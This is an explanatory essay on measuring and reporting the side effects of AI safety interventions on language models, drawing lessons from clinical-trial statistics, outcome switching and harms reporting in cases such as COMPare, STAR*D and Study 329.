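*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin that its data support. The first row of the invented results would read "the loss is below 2.4 points", and readers could decide whether that was good enough. This is far more informative than "no significant drop", but it doesn't commit the researchers to any standard, and the EMA prefers conclusions based on a margin fixed in advance.

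A narrow interval and a sensible margin still prove little if the test is insensitive. Drug regulators use the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. An insensitive measurement makes it harder to show that a drug is better, but easier to show that it is no worse. Letter-scored MMLU is insensitive because it can't detect that a model has stopped writing readable sentences. Adding a million more questions of the same kind would shrink the interval to almost nothing without testing the model's writing.

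Some drug trials add a placebo group to check that the trial can tell a working drug from an inactive one. Researchers could similarly run a deliberately damaged model through their side-effect tests. If its scores look normal, the tests have missed the damage, so normal scores from another model aren't reassuring.

### What do 100 clean answers rule out?

Some side effects are rare but serious, such as a model occasionally telling a patient to stop taking a necessary medicine. A test may then find no failures. The usual formula doesn't work in that case, because with *p* = 0 it gives an interval of zero width, as if the researcher had proved that failure was impossible.

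Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple alternative to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

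This is the *rule of three*, and it works well when *n* is above 30. A hundred clean answers are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, and a thousand with a rate as high as 0.3%. For a service that receives a million such requests a day, 0.3% would mean 3,000 daily failures. A researcher would need 30,000 clean answers to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000.

Most side-effect tests are much smaller than that. A model that refused all 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI might still comply with 0.9% of similar ones.

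The rule also holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. Benchmark prompts rarely are, and asking one question 100 times tests the model on only that question, so the real rate could be higher than the limit.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the limits are easy to misuse in combination. Suppose a model gives 100 clean answers in each of ten categories. Each category's failure rate has an upper limit of 3%, but assuming 3% in all ten at once would be too pessimistic, because 1,000 clean answers limit the overall rate to about 0.3%. One category could still have a failure rate of 3% if the other nine had no failures.

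### Correcting for many tests makes damage harder to see

Researchers who run many tests will find some differences by chance. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence in each test. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies related corrections to every comparison a user runs.

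Correcting for multiple comparisons makes sense when the differences are claimed benefits. A company that tests a drug on 20 symptoms shouldn't get to advertise the one that improved by luck. When the differences are harms, though, the correction makes real ones easier to miss, so the intervention can look safer than it is to the people who use it.

With the same 166 virology questions and a flip rate of 10%, a loss of about 5 points is significant if virology is the only subject tested. If virology is one of 57 subjects and the researcher applies a Bonferroni correction, the threshold rises to about 8 points. The test would detect a true loss of 8 points about 90% of the time without the correction and less than half the time with it. A developer could therefore make damage to virology harder to detect by adding tests of other subjects, such as geography and law.

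Statisticians have faced this problem for decades with the side effects of drugs, because one trial may record hundreds of different complaints. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 184 drug trials from four leading medical journals. Nearly half reported significance tests on adverse events, although such trials are usually too small for this, and only three adjusted for the number of tests. In one trial of 171 patients, 16.7% of the treated group and 21.8% of the placebo group had an adverse event, and the investigators reported no significant increase. Phillips and colleagues calculate that the test had a 13% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and the confidence interval allowed for an increase of nearly 7 percentage points.

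They regard significance tests as a poor basis for judging safety, since a non-significant result doesn't show that a drug is safe and many uncorrected tests produce false alarms. They recommend statistical methods and graphs that help experts spot possible harms among many events. Altman and Bland likewise prefer an estimate of the effect's size to a P value alone. For a trial meant to show that a particular risk has not increased, the EMA describes a non-inferiority comparison with a margin based on the acceptable increase.

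Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons when a researcher claims that a model kept its knowledge in all 57 subjects and requires every subject to pass. Any subject with an unacceptable loss has at most a 2.5% chance of passing its own test. But even if no subject were damaged and each had an independent 80% chance of passing, all 57 would pass only about three times in a million. In practice, a researcher could make this kind of claim only for a few subjects with large tests.

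### Some declines are only noise

Developers can fairly object that critics will always find a decline if they look at enough subtests. If an intervention changed nothing, about half of the 57 subjects would score a little lower, and the chance of at least one "significant" drop would be 76% without correction for multiple comparisons. If every subject had 166 questions and a flip rate of 10%, the score of the worst-affected subject would typically fall by 5 or 6 points.

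Kübler and colleagues saw this kind of noise in real models. They reran a model and then changed its hardware or software. In theory, none of this should matter, but between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped, and the score on one benchmark moved by half a point. Listing only the declines from such an experiment would make a harmless change look damaging.

A simple first check is to count the gains as well as the declines, since noise should produce roughly equal numbers of each. In the steering experiments of Siu and colleagues, harmful changes outnumbered beneficial ones by 515 to 343. If the changes were independent, chance would very rarely produce so large an imbalance, but they probably were not independent.

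Kübler and colleagues offer more formal checks. Their *pooled* test combines all the flips and works best when damage is spread across many benchmarks. Their *max-drop* test is meant for damage concentrated in one benchmark. It compares the largest drop, relative to its expected noise, with the largest drops in simulated data where every flip is equally likely to go either way. RMU's loss in virology would easily be significant on such a test, since it exceeds even the Bonferroni threshold for independent runs, about 18 points.

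The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt a single 5-point decline, but not to dismiss it. A drug company can't cheaply repeat a trial to find out whether one alarming result was chance, but an AI developer can often write more questions and test the same model again. With 1,000 new virology questions and 10% flips, the interval would be about ±2 points, narrow enough to distinguish a real 5-point loss from chance.

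### Another training run may give a different result

All of these intervals describe one trained model. They show how much the score might change with different questions, but not with another training run.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models on harmless instructions and measured how often they then complied with 440 harmful requests. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, compliance was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also varied when they tested one model repeatedly, so some of that gap came from randomness in the answers. Training made the models substantially more compliant in every set-up, so the direction of the side effect was much more reliable than its size.

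Singh found that rankings can be just as unstable. He compressed models with two popular methods and varied only the random sample of text that both used for calibration. In five of eight comparisons, a different sample changed which method ranked higher.

For a claim about a method, the paired interval needs another term. If *s* is the standard deviation between training runs and *r* is the number of runs, the interval for the average loss is roughly

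observed loss ± 1.96 × √(*s*² ÷ *r* + *f* ÷ *n*)

Suppose *s* is 2 points, and the test again has 2,000 questions and a flip rate of 10%. With one run, the interval is ±4.2 points, three times as wide as the question-level interval. Expanding the test to a million questions would narrow it only to ±3.9, while four more runs would narrow it to about ±2.2. It is impossible to estimate *s* from a single run.

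Someone deciding whether to use a particular model can ignore this extra term, because they won't be using another model trained the same way. The term matters when a paper claims that a method has few side effects, or fewer than another method. For example, the five repeats that Qi and colleagues ran on each TAR model don't measure how much damage another training run would have done.

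## What happens in clinical trials when endpoints are chosen or changed late?

A statistical test keeps its promised error rate only if researchers choose the outcome before they see the results. Suppose that a company tests a useless drug on 27 independent outcomes, and that on each one the drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a placebo. The chance that it looks better on at least one of them is

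1 − 0.975²⁷ ≈ 50%

Suppose a company tests useless drugs, measuring 27 independent outcomes for each, and every outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. If the company can choose its primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the drugs will seem to work. Real outcomes tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%. Measuring 27 outcomes is realistic, since that was the median in a group of Danish trials from the 1990s.

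### How trials fix their outcomes

Before a trial enrols patients, the investigators write a *protocol* that specifies the primary and secondary outcomes and how and when they will measure each one. They also enter the outcomes in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Since 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors has required registration before enrolment for publication in its members' journals. Registries that meet the World Health Organization's standards must keep every earlier version of an entry, as Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) note in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, so anyone can compare the published paper with the outcomes first registered.

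Investigators may change a trial's outcomes if, for example, a measurement turns out to be impractical or new evidence shows that it is unreliable. Under CONSORT, the standard reporting guideline for trials, they can make such changes but should declare and explain them in the paper. *Outcome switching* usually means an undeclared change, such as dropping or adding an outcome, swapping a primary outcome with a secondary one, or measuring the same thing at a different time.

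*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) gives the example of a trial of focused ultrasound for tremor, which registered the severity of complications as its primary outcome and improvement in tremor as a secondary one. In the published paper, the primary outcome was improvement in hand tremor after three months. Someone who read only the paper would not know that complications had been the registered primary outcome.

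### The first comparisons of protocols with papers

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 published randomised trials with every article about each trial. The ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995, and the researchers got access to the committees' files when protocols were still mostly confidential.

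Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome in the protocol or the published article, 51 (62%) had changed, added or dropped at least one. None of the articles acknowledged this. Chan and colleagues also asked the investigators whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 teams that replied, 42 said no, although the documents showed unreported outcomes in all 42 of their trials.

Statistically significant results were more likely to appear in full, meaning with enough detail for another researcher to combine them with results from other trials. Chan and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio:

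odds ratio = [*p*<sub>1</sub> ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)] ÷ [*p*<sub>2</sub> ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share of significant outcomes that investigators reported in full, and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the share for non-significant outcomes. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio was 2.4 for measures of benefit, which would result if investigators fully reported 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. It was 4.7 for measures of harm, though that estimate comes from only 18 trials. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* (Dwan, Altman and colleagues, 2014) reports that a review of several such comparisons found odds ratios from 2.2 to 4.7, and changes to primary outcomes in 40% to 62% of trials.

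The evidence that investigators switched outcomes to get significant results is weaker than one might infer from the 62% figure. Of the 51 Danish trials with changes, 16 had changes that favoured significant results, 14 had changes that favoured non-significant results, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Chan and colleagues offer several explanations, including poorly written protocols and a .05 threshold that may misclassify some results. They also point out that investigators sometimes want a non-significant result, especially for harms and in equivalence trials. A non-significant result is also the desired one when a paper on a safety intervention reports that a model's other abilities stayed the same.

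Public registration made it much easier to compare planned outcomes with published ones. Jones and colleagues collected 27 studies that compared registry entries with publications. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies looked at the direction of the changes, and in the median one, half of the changes favoured significant results. In many other cases, the direction was impossible to determine.

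The 31% figure is probably too low, because most of the studies used the registry entry current at the time of their search. The median was 26% in those studies but 41% in the six that used the outcomes registered before enrolment. Jones and colleagues infer that investigators often edit the registry entry later to match the paper. Readers can detect such edits only by checking the entry's dated history.

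### COMPare: 67 trials and 58 letters

These studies described the problem years after the trials were published. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tried to correct the record as each trial appeared. They took every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 and compared it with a protocol dated before the trial began, or with the registry entry from before the start if no such protocol was public. At least three people checked each trial, taking between one and seven hours per trial. The team sent the journal a letter listing any discrepancies.

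A change that the authors had declared in the paper counted as correct reporting, whatever the reason for it. The results were:

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
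| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) needed a letter to the journal correcting their outcome reporting. The journals published 23 of these letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Trial authors declared only about 14% of the outcomes they had added.

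Trial reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best reporting of primary outcomes, but they left out or mislabelled more than half of their secondary outcomes. Good reporting of primary outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee good reporting of the rest. This matters for papers on safety interventions, where the dangerous ability is usually the primary outcome and the side effects are secondary.

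Some of the differences between journals mean little. The *BMJ*'s 25% is one outcome out of four. Its high count of new outcomes comes mostly from a single trial, in which Goldacre and colleagues counted 21 of the journal's 25. That trial measured depression and anxiety at several times that nobody had specified in advance, and counting each questionnaire once would give a much smaller number.

### What editors answered

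The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter. CONSORT lists the journal as endorsing its guideline, but the editors wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They also said there was no space for all secondary outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the new outcomes added in the same papers. They suggested that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves.

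*JAMA* rejected the letters from Goldacre and colleagues partly because they gave too little detail about individual outcomes. The group included this detail in all its later letters to the journal, but *JAMA* published none of those either. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received but left it to the trials' authors to reply, and its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes had been misreported. The *BMJ* published both letters it received online and issued a formal correction for one trial report.

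The longest dispute was with *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Its editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and cautioned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments. They rightly objected that plans can be flawed and that investigators may have good reasons to improve them, but CONSORT already allows for such changes, and COMPare did not penalise those that authors had declared. The editors also preferred protocols to registry entries, yet none of the journal's five trials had a public protocol from before the trial started. When COMPare asked for a protocol that the journal had described as available on request, the drug company replied that it was confidential.

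The editors' better argument was that the discrepancies did not justify changing the interpretation of the trials. Goldacre and colleagues did not test whether the switches made treatments look better, and they acknowledge that many would not change a trial's overall finding. The 87% is the share of trials that broke a reporting rule, and the share that misled readers about a treatment could be much smaller. But readers can't tell which trials misled them without knowing what the researchers had planned and what they left out.

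### What the trials' authors answered

In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the trial teams' replies. Twenty teams responded to the 23 published letters. Some said trials are hard work, that other problems matter more, or that COMPare focused on the negative. One team said its paper had stated that the missing outcomes would be published later, but Goldacre and colleagues could not find that statement.

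PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure, had a more serious defence. It had published its analysis plan before *unblinding*, the point at which investigators learn which patients received which treatment. If the blinding was sound, this is strong evidence against the most worrying kind of switching, in which investigators pick an outcome because it favours one of the drugs. It doesn't explain why the paper did not disclose the changes, though, and the public record was confusing. The registry listed different outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither set matched the protocol from June.

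COMPare's account of these exchanges is not neutral, but the team put its assessment of every outcome online, where authors and editors had good reason to look for mistakes. Goldacre and colleagues acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### Has reporting improved?

More recent figures vary widely with the definition of a change. The 2023 review of discrepancies covered 89 articles and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome. The articles differed so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68% for primary outcomes. Many also didn't record whether authors had declared the change.

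The most favourable result comes from large cancer trials in five journals that had promised to make protocols public. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols*, found an undeclared discrepancy in a primary outcome in only 8 of 215 trials (3.7%). Public protocols may well discourage switching, but this figure is probably an underestimate. The study excluded more than a third of eligible trials because their protocols were not accessible. It also used the latest version of each protocol, so it would have missed any switch that investigators had already written into that version.

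In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) followed registry entries for trials at German university hospitals from the start of each trial to its publication. In a random sample of 292 trials, 55% changed a primary outcome at some point. Many of these changes were small, such as measuring something after 48 hours instead of 24, but 23% of trials added or dropped a primary outcome, or switched an outcome between primary and secondary.

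In 14% of the trials, the latest registry entry matched the paper and only older versions showed a change. Of the 161 trials with any change, two reported it in the publication. Deciding what counts as a change takes judgement, and reviewers comparing registry entries with papers often disagreed at first. Even under a stricter definition, though, disclosure would probably still be poor.

### A surrogate can improve while patients die

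Investigators can also mislead readers with an outcome they chose in advance and reported faithfully. This can happen with a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement used in place of what patients care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain.

The best-known failure of a surrogate measure came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, assuming this would save lives. CAST tested that assumption by measuring deaths. It included only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so the treatment had worked in all of them by the surrogate measure.

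Results published in 1991 for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, showed that 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Extra heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely. The drugs would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats. In model evaluation, letter-scored MMLU is a surrogate for the written answers that users need.

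### What a composite outcome combines

A *composite outcome* counts a patient when any one of several events first occurs. This gives investigators more events to analyse, so they can run a smaller trial. But a common, mild event can determine the result even though the outcome's name includes a rare, serious one.

The DREAM trial, published in 2006, gave rosiglitazone or a placebo to 5,269 people at high risk of diabetes. Its primary outcome was diabetes or death:

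| Outcome | Rosiglitazone | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| Diabetes | 10.6% | 25.0% |
| Death | 1.1% | 1.3% |

The composite outcome of diabetes or death fell by more than half, but almost the entire difference was in diabetes. There were 30 deaths in one group and 33 in the other, so the trial gave no good evidence that the drug prevented deaths. "Reduces diabetes or death" would still be an accurate description of the result. Readers can see which outcome changed because the investigators reported the components separately.

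Dwan and colleagues cite a review of 40 trials with composite outcomes. It concluded that investigators often combined unsuitable components and reported them inadequately, which gave many readers an exaggerated idea of the benefit. In model evaluation, the counterpart is an average over many benchmarks, where better fluency can offset an increase in false refusals.

### Six months or a year?

Measuring the same outcome at a different time can change a trial's result. The CLASS trial compared celecoxib, a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach, with two older painkillers in about 8,000 people with arthritis. The main paper, published in 2000, covered the first six months. Serious ulcer complications occurred at an annual rate of 0.76% with celecoxib and 1.45% with the older drugs. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the difference was significant when the investigators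 also counted less serious ulcers that caused symptoms.

The trial had continued beyond six months, and some patients had been followed for more than a year. Most of the serious complications in the later months occurred in the celecoxib group, and celecoxib showed no clear advantage over the full period. The investigators argued that the later comparison was unreliable because many patients had left the trial by then, at different rates across the groups. This could justify emphasising the six-month results, but readers needed both sets of results to judge whether it did.

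CLASS also departed from its plan, which had specified longer follow-up. Under CONSORT, each time point is a separate outcome, so changing the time point without declaring it counts as outcome switching. Such changes are common. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of trials in digestive and liver medicine, they accounted for 32 of the 76 trials with a major discrepancy. Goldacre and colleagues describe a hepatitis C trial whose registry entry specified measuring the virus at up to eight weeks of treatment, but whose paper gave results only for weeks two and four. The journal's editors insisted that the paper had reported the outcome.

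Model evaluators face the same choice when they decide whether to measure side effects right after an intervention or again after further training.

### STAR*D, nearly twenty years later

Even when the data are available, a misleading result can stay in the literature for a long time. The main papers from STAR\*D, a very large American trial of what to do when a first antidepressant fails, appeared in 2006. In October 2025, Xu, Kim and colleagues, in *Restoring STAR\*D*, reanalysed the patients who had added bupropion or buspirone to their first antidepressant.

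STAR*D's protocol defined remission by a score on the Hamilton scale, which assessors filled in without knowing the patient's treatment. It ruled out using a questionnaire that patients completed at the clinic, because doctors used those answers to adjust treatment. But the trial's summary papers used the questionnaire to report remission and did not disclose that the protocol had excluded it.

Xu and colleagues also found that the original analysis had included 124 patients, 22% of the total, who did not meet the trial's own criteria. Fifty-four of them were already in remission before they started the second drug. The remission rates for the different choices were:

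| Analysis | Bupropion | Buspirone |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, all patients (summary papers) | 39.0% | 32.9% |
| Hamilton scale, all patients (original paper) | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| Hamilton scale, eligible patients only (reanalysis) | 25.0% | 25.8% |

For bupropion, the published rate was 14 points above the rate under the protocol. About 9 of those points came from the choice of scale and 5 from the choice of patients. The difference between scales is partly due to missing data, because the protocol-based analysis counts patients who skipped the final Hamilton assessment as not recovered. When Xu and colleagues estimated the missing scores from the questionnaire, bupropion's rate rose from 25.0% to 29.2%.

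They report that the 5-point difference on the Hamilton scale was not statistically significant. That test is of little use here because it treats the original and reanalysed groups as independent, when most of the patients are in both. The relevant issue is that the 124 patients did not belong in the analysis under the trial's own rules.

In both the original analysis and the reanalysis, the two drugs had similar remission rates on the Hamilton scale. Symptoms had also fallen more with bupropion when measured by the questionnaire, but this advantage disappeared on the scale that the protocol required. STAR*D had no placebo group, so these rates do not show how many patients recovered because of the second drug.

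STAR*D shows how long a correction can take. Xu and colleagues could make one only because the protocol and individual patient data had survived and were open to outsiders. Because the trial is from 2006, it can't show how investigators behave today, and the German registry study is better evidence on that.

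## Why are harms reported worse than benefits in clinical trials?

STAR\*D's investigators planned from the start to measure remission, and the later dispute was about how they had measured it. Harms, meaning a treatment's unwanted effects, are much harder to plan for. A trial usually tests for one main benefit, but a drug can harm almost any part of the body. Many harms are too rare for one trial to detect reliably, and some are unexpected. Staff may also never hear about a harm unless they ask participants about it.

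Trial staff record *adverse events*, which are any unwelcome medical occurrences in a participant. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these from *adverse reactions*, which are events that the treatment caused. Staff often can't tell which is which in a single patient, since a depressed teenager may become suicidal with or without a drug. The evidence of harm comes from comparing the number of events in each group, and that number depends on how staff look for events, what they call them and which ones they publish.

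### Asking patients or waiting for them to speak

Trial staff can ask every patient the same list of questions, or they can ask how the patient has been and write down whatever the patient mentions. If asked only the general question, patients may not mention a symptom that embarrasses them or that they don't connect with the drug.

Suppose that a trial has 200 patients in each group, that 30% of those on the drug and 20% of those on placebo have sexual problems, and that only one in five mentions this unprompted. These invented figures show what each method would find:

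| Method | Drug | Placebo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every patient | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) | 10 points | 1.6 to 18.4 |
| Wait for patients to mention it | 12 (6%) | 8 (4%) | 2 points | −2.3 to 6.3 |

Suppose patients on a drug report a side effect 1.5 times as often as the control group, whether staff ask about it or wait for patients to mention it. Waiting could still make the side effect seem to affect 6% of patients on the drug instead of 30%, and the difference between the groups would no longer be statistically significant. Two equally harmful drugs could also look very different if one company asked and the other waited.

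Asking every patient about a harm doesn't help if the question is poor. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes GlaxoSmithKline's analysis of its trials of paroxetine, an antidepressant, in children and adolescents. Reviewers who didn't know which treatment each patient had received read the adverse event reports and found suicide-related events in 3.4% of patients on paroxetine and 0.9% on placebo. Yet the questions about suicide on the trials' depression rating scales showed no difference between the groups.

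Poor interviewing may be part of the reason. Spielmans and colleagues cite a study of recorded interviews from two antidepressant trials in adults, in which 81% lacked adequate follow-up questions. They are not neutral, because they are defending an official warning about antidepressants, but the paroxetine figures come from the manufacturer. Investigators need structured questions about expected harms and open-ended reports to catch unexpected ones, and readers need to know which method produced each number.

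### Three events on placebo, or twelve?

The number of harms reported also depends on when staff stop counting and which group they assign each event to. The Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study randomly assigned 439 adolescents to fluoxetine, talking therapy, both, or placebo for 12 weeks. Its main safety paper reported suicidal events in 10 patients on fluoxetine (9.2%) and 3 on placebo (2.7%), a significant difference.

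A later paper from the same trial, on suicidal events over 36 weeks, reported events in 16 patients on fluoxetine (14.7%) and 12 on placebo (10.7%), a difference that was not significant. Spielmans and colleagues point out that nine of the 12 "placebo" patients were taking an antidepressant when the event occurred. Four had left the trial and started medication elsewhere, and five had started it after the placebo phase ended. A note under a table in the later paper reported that, among patients still on their assigned treatment, the risk was significantly higher with fluoxetine.

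When measuring benefits, trials normally count patients in the group they were originally assigned to, because this preserves the random assignment. When patients switch treatments, this rule tends to make the groups look more alike, so a benefit is usually harder to show. Using the same rule for harms tends to shrink the difference between groups, which makes a drug look safer.

### What journal articles leave out

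Many of the adverse events that trial staff do record are left out of journal articles. In *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016) reviewed 28 studies that compared published articles with unpublished sources, such as registry entries and the detailed reports that companies submit to regulators. When both covered the same trials, a median of 46% of the published documents contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. In the studies that also counted individual events, the published versions alone would have missed between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%.

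These omissions changed estimates of risk less than one might expect. Golder and colleagues found 20 pooled analyses run with and without unpublished data. Adding the unpublished data narrowed the confidence interval in 15, but made a non-significant increase in risk significant in only three, and did the reverse in one. Perhaps articles often omit events from both groups at similar rates, so the ratio between the groups stays roughly the same. But the published intervals were often so wide that almost any new result would have fallen within them, and Golder and colleagues warn against concluding that the missing data don't matter. Their review may also overstate the difference between published and unpublished data, since researchers who find a large discrepancy are more likely to publish it.

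None of this shows that harms fare worse than benefits, because articles might omit both equally. Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, compared the two in 202 drug trials that had results in both the registry and a journal. They called reporting complete if it included the figures another researcher would need to pool the results:

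| Result | Complete in the registry | Complete in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |

Complete reporting was less common in the articles than in the registry, by 10 percentage points for the primary outcome, 28 for adverse events and 36 for serious adverse events, such as those causing death or hospitalization. More than a third of the articles didn't give the number of serious events in each group, although the investigators had almost always entered it in the registry.

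The registry's format probably explains much of this. Investigators fill in a standard form, and registry staff check it before the results go online, whereas the author of an article can leave harms out. Riveros and colleagues suggest that journals adopt a similar template. Their sample included only trials with results posted in the registry, so it can't show how well the registry works for trials in general.

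Of the 192 articles that did not list every adverse event, 85 reported only the most common ones and 29 reported only those that differed significantly between groups. Reporting only significant differences would omit the sexual side effect in the invented trial if staff had waited for patients to mention it. Reporting only common events can also hide clear differences. The registry itself lets investigators leave out non-serious events that affect no more than 5% of patients. In a trial with 500 patients per group, 20 cases on the drug and none on placebo would fall below that threshold, even though the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

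### Study 329 and "emotional lability"

Readers can miss a harm in a published table if it is mislabeled. The best-known example is Study 329, a paroxetine trial. According to Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*, 275 adolescents with major depression took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. The 2001 article on the trial concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

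Other researchers reanalysed the trial in 2015 and concluded that it showed neither effectiveness nor safety. They found that the article and the company's report had mostly labelled suicide-related events "emotional lability", according to Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug “ineffective and unsafe” for teens* (2015). The term normally means rapid changes of mood, so few doctors who saw it in a table would have thought of a suicide attempt.

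To find the mislabelled events, the researchers had to go back to the case report forms, on which staff had recorded what happened to each patient. They had these forms for 34% of the participants. Less detailed data would not have been enough because, as Zarin and Tse (2016) explain in *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, each description has already been turned into a code by the time a company's dataset is ready for analysis. Anyone who reanalyses that dataset will therefore count as many cases of "emotional lability" as the company did.

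Zarin and Tse argue that detecting most of the other problems with the paroxetine trials didn't require such detailed records. A registry would have revealed the unpublished trials and the changes to Study 329's outcomes. Zarin and Tse worked on ClinicalTrials.gov and had a reason to stress its value, but their distinction between problems a registry can reveal and problems that require detailed records is sound.

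Relabelling events also takes judgement, which can introduce a new bias. For its own review, the FDA commissioned a panel at Columbia University to classify events from 23 antidepressant trials in young people. The panel used a standard scheme and didn't know who had received which treatment. According to Spielmans and colleagues, it found an odds ratio of 1.71 (interval 1.14 to 2.77) for suicidal thoughts and behaviour on antidepressants compared with placebo. None of the patients died by suicide. The FDA responded in October 2004 with the warning that Spielmans and colleagues defend.

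Correcting the record has taken far longer. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents, along with allegations that it had helped prepare a misleading article on Study 329. The journal put no notice on the article until 30 September 2025, when it published an expression of concern and said that a review was under way. Three weeks earlier, a lawyer had sued the journal's owner and publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge later dismissed the suit (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). The lawyer was still waiting for the outcome of the journal's review in April 2026, and Retraction Watch listed no retraction as of late June.

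### What the guidelines require

CONSORT originally had only one item on harms. Its authors added an extension, CONSORT Harms, in 2004 and updated it in 2022. Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues (2013), in *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, list the ten recommendations of the first version. The main guideline now covers harms in more detail too, as Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out. These are the requirements that matter most here:

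| Subject | CONSORT Harms 2004 | CONSORT Harms 2022 | CONSORT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Define each adverse event | Fully define the harms chosen in advance | Say how harms were defined |
| Collection | Say how and when staff collected the information | Say how and when staff assessed each harm | Say how staff assessed harms, for example systematically or not |
| Unplanned harms | Separate expected from unexpected events where relevant | Say whether and how investigators identified them, and how they selected them | Declare outcomes and analyses that were not planned, with reasons |
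| Results | Give the absolute risk of each event in each group | Give results for each group, and say so if there were no harms | Give all harms or unintended events in each group |
| Omitted outcomes | No item | Explain the omission and say where to find the data | No separate item |

Investigators can't preregister a harm that nobody expects, so they have to be free to add it later. That freedom also lets them choose which unexpected harms to report, unless they explain how they made the selection. The 2022 item on unplanned harms deals with this problem.

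The 2022 version asked for "all important harms", which let authors decide what was important after seeing the results. CONSORT 2025 removes that choice by asking for all harms. Hopewell and colleagues recommend that authors keep using the Harms extension until its developers align it with the new guideline.

### How well do trials comply?

Hodkinson and colleagues compared seven audits covering almost 800 trials. In most of the audits, fewer than a fifth of trials adequately defined adverse events. The share of trials that described how staff collected data on harms ranged from 10% in an audit of blood pressure trials to 89% in an audit limited to leading general journals.

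Harms reporting is not much better in more recent audits of individual fields. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* checked eight trials against the 2022 version. The median trial met 50% of the applicable items, and none reached the review's 70% threshold for adequate reporting.

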